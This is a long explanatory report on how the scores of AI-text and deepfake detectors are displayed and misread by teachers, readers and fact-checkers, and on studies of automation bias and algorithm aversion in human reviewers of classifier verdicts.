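### What a displayed percentage can mean

Suppose a detector shows "80% AI" beside an article. Schnell points out that readers can't tell from the percentage sign what the detector measured, so the figure could mean several things.

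| What the figure measures | What "80% AI" would mean |
|---|---|
| Probability | Of many similar articles with this result, 80% are AI-written |
| Share of the text | The detector attributes 80% of the text to AI |
| Confidence in a label | The model gives the label "AI" a score of 0.8, which may not match any real frequency |
| Percentile | The article looks more like AI writing than 80% of a reference collection |

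A percentage from an AI text detector can mean the share of the text that AI wrote or the probability that the writer used AI at all. Most readers will probably assume the first meaning, but commercial detectors often report the second, and the two can be far apart. If AI wrote one of an article's ten equally long paragraphs, a good detector might report a 10% share of AI text and a 99% probability that the writer used AI.

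A detector score of 100% is plausible as the share of a text flagged as AI-written, but not as the probability that an AI wrote it. Schnell shows that certainty about an AI author would require a text that no human could have written, which is hard to believe of ordinary prose.

Two detectors can also give the same article similar percentages that mean different things. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". *IdeaLens* gives the op-ed a 98.3% probability of having AI-generated ideas, above the detector's cut-off of 86.3%. Pangram's figure describes the wording, while the *IdeaLens* figure is a model's estimate of where the ideas came from. The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, which neither percentage can confirm or refute.

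### Turnitin's asterisk

Turnitin's percentage is the share of a document's qualifying text, meaning its ordinary prose, that the detector labels as AI-written. If a lab report is mostly tables and formulas, and the detector labels 8 of its 20 prose sentences as AI-written, Turnitin shows 40%, even though those sentences might fill only a tenth of the report. A teacher could misread the figure as a 40% chance that the student cheated, or as meaning that AI wrote two-fifths of the whole report.

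According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?*, scores from 1% to 19% appear as an asterisk, with no highlighted passages. The asterisk doesn't establish that the student used a little AI, because the underlying score may be a false positive. It doesn't rule out substantial AI use either, since a 3,000-word essay with a true AI share of 19% would contain 570 words of AI writing.

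The display also changes abruptly at the cut-off. If 19 sentences in a 100-sentence essay are labelled "AI", the teacher sees only an asterisk. If 20 are, the teacher sees a percentage and highlighted text, which looks like much stronger evidence.

### Pangram's three shares

Pangram's detector separates AI-written text from text that a person wrote with AI assistance. According to Pangram, version 3.1 gave a label, a score from 0 to 1 for the level of AI involvement, and a separate confidence level of high, medium or low. A score of 0.5 with high confidence meant that AI had probably played a partial role. A reader who saw only the 0.5 could have taken the result as inconclusive.

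The label "AI-assisted" covers different kinds of help. Pangram says common causes include using tools such as Grammarly, asking a chatbot to smooth out paragraphs, and translating text into English. A publisher that forbids AI drafting might allow all three.

As with the admissions essays, counting partial AI use as AI produces many more false accusations. Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* reports that version 3.0 labelled 1 in 15,000 human-written essays fully AI-generated, but about 1 in 700 lightly AI-assisted. A reader who treats every label except "fully human-written" as an accusation would wrongly accuse about 25 times as many writers as one who acts only on "fully AI-generated". By default, version 3.0 showed free users lightly AI-assisted text as human, so they and paying subscribers could get different answers about the same essay.

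On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack gave its readers access to the AI detector Pangram. Readers can scan posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words published since the announcement, according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026). The scan estimates how much of the text is human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, as a Substack writer explains in *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*.

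Suppose a detector rates a post as 40% AI-generated, 34% AI-assisted and 26% human-written. One reader could call it 40% AI, and another could call it 74% by including the AI-assisted text. *IdeaLens* counts AI-assisted text at half weight, so it would score the post at 57% and classify the whole post as AI.

Some readers will also take the figure as a measure of effort. Substack warned them that Pangram can't detect whether "great human care" went into a text or whether the writer used AI as a source. In *On Substack-Pangram Partnership*, Alberto quotes this warning and expects many people to ignore it. He still supports the feature because he thinks it will deter people from publishing AI writing as their own.

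Alberto also notes that Pangram processes text in chunks, so a post can score 100% human even when part of it, scanned separately, scores 100% AI. Short texts are a particular problem because Pangram 3.1 could locate AI writing only to within about 75 words, which is most of a 100-word comment.

Substack does not penalise writers for their results or make their posts harder to find. Writers can turn off detection, report results they think are wrong and remove them, according to a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, so a missing result is not evidence for or against AI use. Writers can also add a statement headed "How I make this" to explain details that a percentage doesn't show, such as that AI only translated the post, but readers have to trust the writer's account.

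Some writers object strongly to the feature. One called it "guilty until proven human", according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The comparison with a trial is exaggerated, since Substack itself imposes no punishment, but it does in effect leave the verdict to readers, who each choose their own cut-off. A writer who removes a mistaken result can't reach everyone who has already seen it.

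### From a suspect video to a published rating

Fact-checkers must reach conclusions they can defend in public. Much of what is known about how they use detectors comes from WITNESS, an organisation that works on video and human rights. In March 2023 it set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspect recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) draws on two years of the Force's cases and on interviews with the people involved.

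Suppose someone uses a messaging app to send a fact-checker a video in which a government minister appears to admit taking a bribe. She runs it through three free detectors. The first shows "74% likely to be fake", the second "70% human" and the third "no deepfake detected".

A fact-checker can't average the results from several detectors, because the detectors may be designed to detect different things. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes tests by WITNESS staff in February 2024, in which a tool for spotting AI-generated images rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as likely to be real. Some AI companies offer detectors that recognise only the output of their own products, so a negative result from one of these doesn't rule out other products as the source.

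A detector's result can depend on which copy of a file the fact-checker tests. Testers ran an audio detector on a robocall that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The detector rated a downloaded file of the call 74% likely to be fake, but rated a recording of the same call "highly likely real". Cropping an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon changed another detector's answer. Messaging apps and social media compress files even when nobody intends to deceive, so the fact-checker should look for the earliest and clearest copy before running the detectors again.

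The fact-checker then looks for evidence outside the file. The news agency Storyful checks the date, location and source of each clip, according to The Media Copilot's *Can You Trust That Clip?*. Poynter (2026) suggests finding out who first posted a video and whether that person has posted dubious material before. Human rights researchers also use satellite images, witnesses and other footage of the same event. In one Rapid Response Force case, detectors gave conflicting results about an image. Investigators established that it was authentic by tracing related accounts and comparing it with similar images.

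A genuine video may not support the claim that comes with it. For example, a video of a minister confessing could be an unaltered clip from a comedy sketch. Chen distinguishes between authentication, which establishes where an item came from, and verification, which establishes whether it shows what people say it shows.

Finally, the fact-checker has to choose a rating and explain it. The Reuters Institute article advises publishing the tools used, their known limitations and how to interpret their confidence levels. Suppose she finds another recording of the same event in which the minister refuses the bribe. She could write: "Altered. A second recording shows that the minister refused the money. One of three detectors also flagged the video, but our copy was heavily compressed." If she finds no other recording and can't trace the source, she could write: "Unproven. We don't know where this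 video came from, and the detectors disagreed." The detector results are the same in both cases, but the other evidence changes the rating.

anlen and Wojciak report that fact-checkers often have to rely mainly on detectors for secretly recorded phone calls, which have no visible location and can't be checked with a reverse image search. Human specialists can still catch some of the detectors' errors. Before Ghana's last general election, specialists noticed that a detector had wrongly flagged an audio recording of the country's president.

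### What WITNESS wants detectors to explain

Many deepfake checkers are built without input from journalists, according to a workshop report described in Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. The fact-checkers interviewed for *TRIED* often had trouble interpreting confidence scores. WITNESS has therefore proposed a standard for detection tools, covering performance on real-world material, transparency, accessibility, fairness, upkeep and fit with other verification methods.

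According to anlen and Wojciak, a detector's report should explain what kinds of manipulation it can find, what broad types of data its developers trained it on and when they last updated it. The report should mark the moments or regions that look manipulated and warn users when the material is unlike the detector's training data. In one case from Sudan, specialists struggled to verify a recorded conversation because their tool couldn't process the local language. Readers could easily have mistaken a low score from that tool for evidence that the recording was genuine.

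The proposal also calls for more precise wording than "real" or "fake". A video with an AI-generated voice-over may still carry an accurate message, and people can deceive others without AI. A phrase such as "synthetic voice, original pictures" would be more useful to a fact-checker than either label.

Vendors can't safely explain everything about a detector, because people who know exactly what it looks for can learn to avoid it. WITNESS recommends publishing general information about a detector without its source code or the specific patterns it searches for. This seems a sensible compromise, but the recommendations rest on casework and interviews. An experiment could test whether fact-checkers make better decisions when they receive this information.

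### Journalists role-play with a detector

Before designing the display for a detector called DeFake, Sohrawardi, Seng and colleagues interviewed 11 journalists who verified news and had them try early versions of the tool, as described in *DeFaking Deepfakes*. Most of the journalists were willing to accept more false positives if the tool missed fewer fakes. One warned that false positives could discredit people who had filmed real events.

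The journalists mainly wanted evidence they could follow up and explain to their own readers. The designers included several analyses on a timeline but put a simpler summary first, with an overall verdict and a "fakeness" percentage, to avoid distracting users with detail at the start. As a result, journalists see the verdict before the reasons for it. Colours marked videos and parts of videos as fake, suspicious or real.

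In a later study, *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Sohrawardi and colleagues gave DeFake to 24 US journalists in a role-playing exercise modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. Each journalist faced breaking-news scenarios with videos that might be fake. They decided how to investigate, when to use the detector and whether to publish. This let the researchers follow each decision from the first suspicion to publication.

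The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes how journalists used a deepfake detector to check videos. They usually tried traditional methods first, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they were short of time or ran into other obstacles. They checked videos more thoroughly when the story could have a large social or political impact. But a few relied too heavily on the detector, especially when it agreed with their first impression.

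*What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that journalists also over-relied on the detector when their other checks had been inconclusive. When the detector contradicted their other checks, they often became less certain. Some began to doubt steps they had already taken or to suspect other characters in the scenario, so a single result could change how they judged evidence unrelated to the pixels.

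The study is small, and all the participants had access to the detector, so it can't show how many would have decided better without it. But the researchers built the tool themselves and still recommended caution in releasing such tools until journalists better understand their limitations. This makes their warning more credible than a similar one from a competitor.

### Detector results in automated fact-checking

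Software can also misinterpret a detector's verdict. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated fact-checker for claims that combine an image and text. A language model gathers evidence using tools such as web search and image analysis. Two AI agents, one sceptical and one supportive, then debate the claim, and a third model gives the verdict.

The researchers compared this system with a hybrid that also received a deepfake detector's label ("real" or "fake") and confidence score. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate into a single number from 0 to 1.

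| Test set | Best detector alone, F1 | Fact-checker with detector, F1 | Fact-checker alone, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DGM4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Adding the detector made the fact-checking system worse on both sets. In MMFakeBench, most false claims had misleading text or used an image out of context, and only a minority had visibly manipulated images. A detector could correctly label a photograph "real" when the caption was false, and the system could then treat that label as evidence for the caption.

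The test puts the detectors at a disadvantage because it scored them on whether the whole claim was true, and they were built to examine only the image. It also used only one way of passing on the result, and the outcome might have been different if the system had received a narrower statement, such as "no sign of pixel manipulation, caption not checked". A journalist who sees the word "real" beside a photograph could make the same mistake as the software and assume the whole claim is true.

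### Six ways to show one result

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspect clips, 100 of them fabricated. Its detector flags 80 of the fabricated clips and 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so 80 of the 125 flagged clips, or 64%, are fabricated. The newsroom could show a flag in at least six ways.

| Format | What the fact-checker might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "64% probability of fabrication" |
| Verbal label | "Probably fabricated" |
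| Colour band | Amber, for "suspicious" |
| Natural frequencies | "Of 125 clips flagged, 80 were fabricated" |
| Inconclusive | "The detector cannot settle this case" |
| Forensic scale | "Moderate support for fabrication" |

The percentage keeps the most detail, but it is correct only when 10% of incoming clips are fabricated. If 1% were fabricated, a flagged clip would have a 14% probability of being fabricated. A vendor that doesn't know what share of a newsroom's incoming clips are fabricated can't show the right percentage.

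A verbal label avoids false precision, but people give the same words very different meanings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the US intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

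Experiments have found a similar problem in climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to put numbers on such phrases after reading them in the panel's own sentences. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look those up. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought the answers closer to the intended meaning. A detector could likewise show "probably fabricated (50–80%)", provided the range was based on suitable tests.

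Readers can also infer too much from a label about AI. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label made people in the United States and Britain rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without human help. CJR similarly warns that a reporter might dismiss a photograph rated "30 percent artificial" as fake, even if someone had used AI only to correct its colours.

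Colour bands are quick to read and suit deciding which clips to examine first. But the designer has to choose the cut-offs between colours, and two clips with almost the same score can fall in different bands. DeFake's design process did not compare its colours with other formats, so it provides no evidence that the colours improve decisions.

Natural frequencies have the best experimental support for helping people combine a base rate with a test's error rates, although most people still get such problems wrong even with them. To use them, a newsroom would have to record how its past cases turned out. Clips that nobody could resolve would be missing from those counts, and they may well be the hardest.

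An "inconclusive" result is useful only if it comes with a reason. anlen and Wojciak report that poor recordings led to inconclusive results in cases from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela. A fact-checker who gets a result like that should look for a better copy. But another copy may not help if the detector has analysed a clear one and found evidence on both sides. Readers can't tell which situation they are in if the display uses the same word for both.

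### The verbal scales of forensic science

Forensic scientists often use the likelihood ratio to report how strongly their evidence supports one explanation over another. The newsroom's detector flags 80% of fabricated clips and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16.

The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, 2015) includes an example scale for expressing likelihood ratios in words.

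| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the second |
|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

On this scale, the flag gives moderate support for fabrication. This wording stays correct when the base rate changes, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common fabricated clips are. The fact-checker then combines the flag with the other evidence. She is better placed than the vendor to do this because she knows far more about where the clip came from.

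The ratio depends on the kind of clip. If heavy compression reduced the detection rate to 50% and raised the false positive rate to 25%, the ratio would fall to 2, the bottom of the scale. A vendor that tested only clean videos would be wrong to promise moderate support for every clip.

People also misread these scales. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Likelihood Ratios in Forensic Science Evidence*, gave 404 participants a summary of a burglary trial that included an expert's evidence. They varied the strength of the evidence and expressed it as a number, in words, in a table or on a visual scale. Participants given numbers changed their beliefs by amounts closest to what the expert intended.

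Words worked particularly badly for weak evidence. Some people who read that the evidence weakly supported the prosecution became less convinced of the defendant's guilt, when they should have become slightly more convinced. A fact-checker could similarly take "weak support for fabrication" as a sign that a video is genuine.

Readers can easily misunderstand a number too, confusing "this result is 16 times as likely if the clip is fabricated" with "the clip is 16 times as likely to be fabricated as genuine". The second statement is true only if fabricated and genuine clips were equally likely before the test. In the newsroom example, a flagged clip is less than twice as likely to be fabricated as genuine.

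None of these experiments used deepfake detectors or working fact-checkers, so they don't establish which display a newsroom should buy. For now, the most defensible choice is probably a short phrase with a number beside it, followed by the reasons for the result and what the detector didn't check. A vendor without suitable error rates would do better to leave out the number than to invent one.

### When hedging goes wrong

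Careful wording, such as a long list of caveats, could drive fact-checkers away. They told WITNESS that if a tool doesn't seem useful, they drop it and don't return. A journalist with an hour to publish may get little help from "moderate support". The tools' marketing also encourages people to expect more certainty. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), one vendor says of the detection problem on its website, "We solved it", while an employee of another company calls its detector one "layer of confirmation".

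Hedging may also help people who want to deny real events. As convincing fakes become common, genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate called a video of his own public speech a deepfake. Specialists from the Rapid Response Force confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to provide evidence. A detector can point to a trace of manipulation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so a politician can respond to "No manipulation detected" by claiming that the detector missed it.

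How much such claims help politicians seems to depend on the form of the evidence against them. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but little among people who had seen it on video. The experiments did not include hedged detector results, and trust in video may have fallen since then.

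Overconfident results can do at least as much damage. Online detectors flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. A confident false positive is far more useful than an "inconclusive" result to someone who wants to dismiss real footage. Anyone can also try several detectors online for free and publish the result that suits them.

Readers seem to tolerate uncertainty if it is specific. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. A fact-checker who is cautious about the detector can still state a firm conclusion when other evidence supports it. If other cameras filmed the Ghanaian speech and witnesses heard it, the article can say plainly that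 the speech took place, whatever the detector shows.

Calling a recording "unverified" may not be enough to prevent harm. In January 2024, a recording spread online of a high school principal in Pikesville, Maryland, seeming to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many journalists still came to interview parents and other residents. CJR argues that this coverage amplified the allegation, and the principal received death threats. Investigators later established that an employee had faked his voice with AI. The outlets were accurate in calling the clip unverified, but they could have waited to publish until they knew more.

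## How a machine's verdict changes the judgement of human reviewers

Institutions often rely on a person to catch a classifier's mistakes before acting on its output. But the reviewer usually sees that output first, and it can change what they look for and how they weigh what they find, as it did for some of the journalists who role-played using a deepfake detector. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accusing an honest student because of a wrong flag, and an error of omission by passing an essay full of invented references because the detector didn't flag it.

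Institutions are much more likely to hear about wrongful accusations than about AI-written essays that passed, because an accused student may appeal but nobody complains about a missed essay.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Much of the research on automation bias began with aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that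 the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%.

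The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 events correctly, against 83.7 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. On the 12 events where it failed, they made about six more errors than students without it. If errors on those 12 events were about twice as serious as the rest, the students would have done better without the aid.

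In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated system didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. This may be because trained people can check an instruction they receive, but have no sign that anything needs checking when an alert is missing.

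Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces both errors to attention. People monitor a machine poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Reliability makes this worse, because someone who has checked a machine many times and found nothing wrong has little reason to check again. In experiments the review covers, people caught far fewer failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more often and made fewer errors. An instructor who answers mainly for returning 200 marks on time has an incentive to check less.

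### Right and wrong advice

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 40 real faces and 40 AI-generated ones. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real, supposedly from an AI or from other people. The researchers had invented the predictions and made half of them wrong. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones.

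*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a much more accurate AI system. In its final experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right on 92.5% of pairs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant on claims about which the model had low confidence. In the version included here, participants saw the evidence the assistant had gathered but not its conclusion.

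| Task | Advice right: people alone | Advice right: with help | Advice wrong: people alone | Advice wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-generated faces (Pearson and colleagues) | 67% | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Matching faces (Kokje and colleagues) | 89% | 94% | 74% | 72% |
| Fact-checking, evidence only (*Human-AI Complementarity*) | 71% | 79% | 62% | 64% |

In the first row, the figures for people alone come from an earlier study, and in the second, they come from participants' decisions before they saw any advice. For the faces in the first row, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 66%. This is unsurprising, because the advice was right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Participants weren't told how poor the advice was, and their pay didn't depend on their performance.

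Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

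Some people also defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to review student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either an AI or a human. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrections left 22% more unfairness if they believed an AI had given it, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The attribution made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. An accusation of cheating is closer to the harsh mark, so this is a bad sign for students whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

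Other studies found a weaker effect or none. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, people followed the supposed AI about as often as the supposed humans. But among participants given AI advice, those with a more favourable view of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student. The students moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards other students', although the two kinds of advice were of similar quality. Their estimates also improved more with GPT-4's advice, so relying on the machine did no harm in this case.

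A machine's verdict can change a reviewer's confidence as well as their answer. In *PITCH* (2024), 100 people judged whether audio clips were deepfakes with the help of a machine's prediction. They became more confident when the prediction matched their judgement, whether or not they were right. A university hearing panel could easily count a detector's error twice if it treats an instructor's confidence as separate evidence when that confidence came from the detector.

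### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers often disagree with a classifier, and often wrongly, so automation bias doesn't fully explain how they respond to its verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and judging whether headlines were true. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

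Correct advice contradicted a person's own answer in 21% of cases, and the person adopted it only 34% of the time. Wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in 13% of cases, and the person kept their answer 80% of the time. In every 100 cases, people therefore rejected correct advice about 14 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about three times.

Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. With an adviser that is right 77% of the time, the net gain is about three points.

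People show the same reluctance when judging deepfakes. In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, people judged a video, saw a detector's prediction and could then revise their answer. They revised it 24% of the time and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time. Their caution was partly justified, because the detector was only about 65% accurate on new videos, according to *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025).

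Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for a general reluctance to use algorithms. In the 2015 experiments that gave it the name, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. Other researchers have found the opposite, which they call algorithm appreciation. Fu and Hanaki's review of this work cites evidence that experts rely on algorithms less than other people do, and that people rely on them less for tasks that seem subjective. A teacher who believes that judging prose is a matter of taste and experience might therefore dismiss even a good detector.

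Visible errors also reduce reliance on newer systems. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less after seeing more errors. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to reduce use more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

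Reviewers may also reject a flag because accepting it would mean accusing someone. PsyPost describes an experiment led by Riccardo Loconte in which 373 people supervised an AI lie detector. Participants tended to override the machine because they were reluctant to call anyone a liar. An instructor may be even more reluctant to accuse a student they know.

### Ignored alarms and rare targets

Reviewers who see many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85 to 99% of alarms from medical devices required no action. It had received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarm problems over three and a half years, and a common cause was that staff had grown used to constant alarms.

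In laboratory experiments from the 1990s, Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Reviewers who treat a detector's flags this way will miss many of the guilty items it catches. In the earlier example, one item in 1,000 is guilty, the detector catches 90% of guilty items, and 8.3% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who investigates a random 8.3% of those flags will find only about 7.5% of the guilty items.

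False alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts were more likely to ignore real ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often spotted the conflict before the alert. A reviewer who can quickly check a flag against good evidence has less reason to start ignoring flags.

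People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools among pictures of other objects, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. They gave up the search sooner when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task if people could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty key presses. Such slips can't easily explain the results for the radiologists who missed more cancers in ordinary screening than in a test set.

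A detector makes this problem worse for anyone who checks what it has passed. In the first section's example, 20% of all the essays were AI-written, but only about 2.5% of the unflagged ones were (200 of 8,120). A lecturer who reads the unflagged essays therefore has few AI-written ones to find, and already has a signal that each essay is fine.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A statistical tool uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

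De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff took the scores into account, since their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, but they had the caller's account of what had happened and could look up the family's history.

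This is reassuring evidence from real decisions with serious consequences, but it comes from one office. The staff were experienced, and many had made these decisions before the tool arrived. A new employee who has always worked with the score might not notice as readily when it is wrong.

Deference seems to be most likely when people are busy, have not yet formed a view and would need extra effort to check the machine, as in the flight simulator. People tend to discount the machine's verdict once they have committed to an answer, seen the machine fail or found evidence that contradicts it. The same reviewer can do both, as when an instructor accepts every unflagged essay without thought but stubbornly rejects a correct flag on a favourite student's work.

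### What a reviewer can add

The Allegheny staff had information that the tool didn't, but a reviewer who sees only the essay and the detector's score is in a much weaker position. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 essays, of which 900 are AI-written and 100 are not. The 100 human-written essays were flagged because they read like AI writing, and they will probably read that way to the reviewer too. If she upholds 95% of the correct flags and 90% of the false ones, precision rises only from 90% to 90.5%, and 90 honest students still face an accusation.

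Now suppose she can also see drafts and talk to the student, and so upholds only 20% of the false flags. Precision rises to 97.7%, and 20 honest students face an accusation. The improvement comes entirely from evidence the detector didn't have, since she is no better at reading prose than before.

Even without new evidence, a reviewer can add something if they read the material differently from the classifier. In a University of Florida study (2026), AI programs identified fake faces in still photographs with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. With videos, the programs did no better than chance, and people outperformed them. A human check is therefore much more useful for videos than for photographs, at least with the programs in that study.

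*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) examined Groh and colleagues' deepfake data to see which features of a video people and the detector used. The detector generally made better use of the available information than people did, and much better use of certain features. Seeing its predictions didn't necessarily stop people from using features that it made little or no use of. A good reviewing process would direct people to those features, but an institution would first have to identify them.

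Reviewers vary widely in their ability to recognise AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users of language models accurately identified AI-written articles, even when someone had paraphrased them to avoid detection. People who rarely or never used such models did poorly and were overconfident. Seniority in a department doesn't predict this skill, so a university that wants human readers to check its detector should test them first.

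### Judging before seeing the score

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the score. Kokje and colleagues tested a version of this in their final experiment. In one condition, participants saw the software's prediction together with the faces. In another, they decided first and saw the prediction only if it differed from their decision. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

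| Error | Prediction shown from the start | Prediction shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the software without seeing its prediction | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Judging before seeing the software's predictions more than halved the number of wrong predictions that people accepted after seeing them. But when a participant had independently made the same mistake as the software, no disagreement prompted them to reconsider. With those cases included, people agreed with more of the software's mistakes when they judged first than when they saw its predictions from the start. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the two conditions.

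*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a similar result for deepfakes. AI advice improved detection, but it made no difference whether people saw the advice immediately or after a first judgement. Judging first is still useful because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice, which an institution can use to find out whether its reviewers contribute anything.

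Letting people ask for advice didn't help either. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 80 participants could request the prediction, and did so in about 27% of cases. They tended to follow the predictions they requested, so they did better when the prediction was right and worse when it was wrong.

### Showing confidence or evidence

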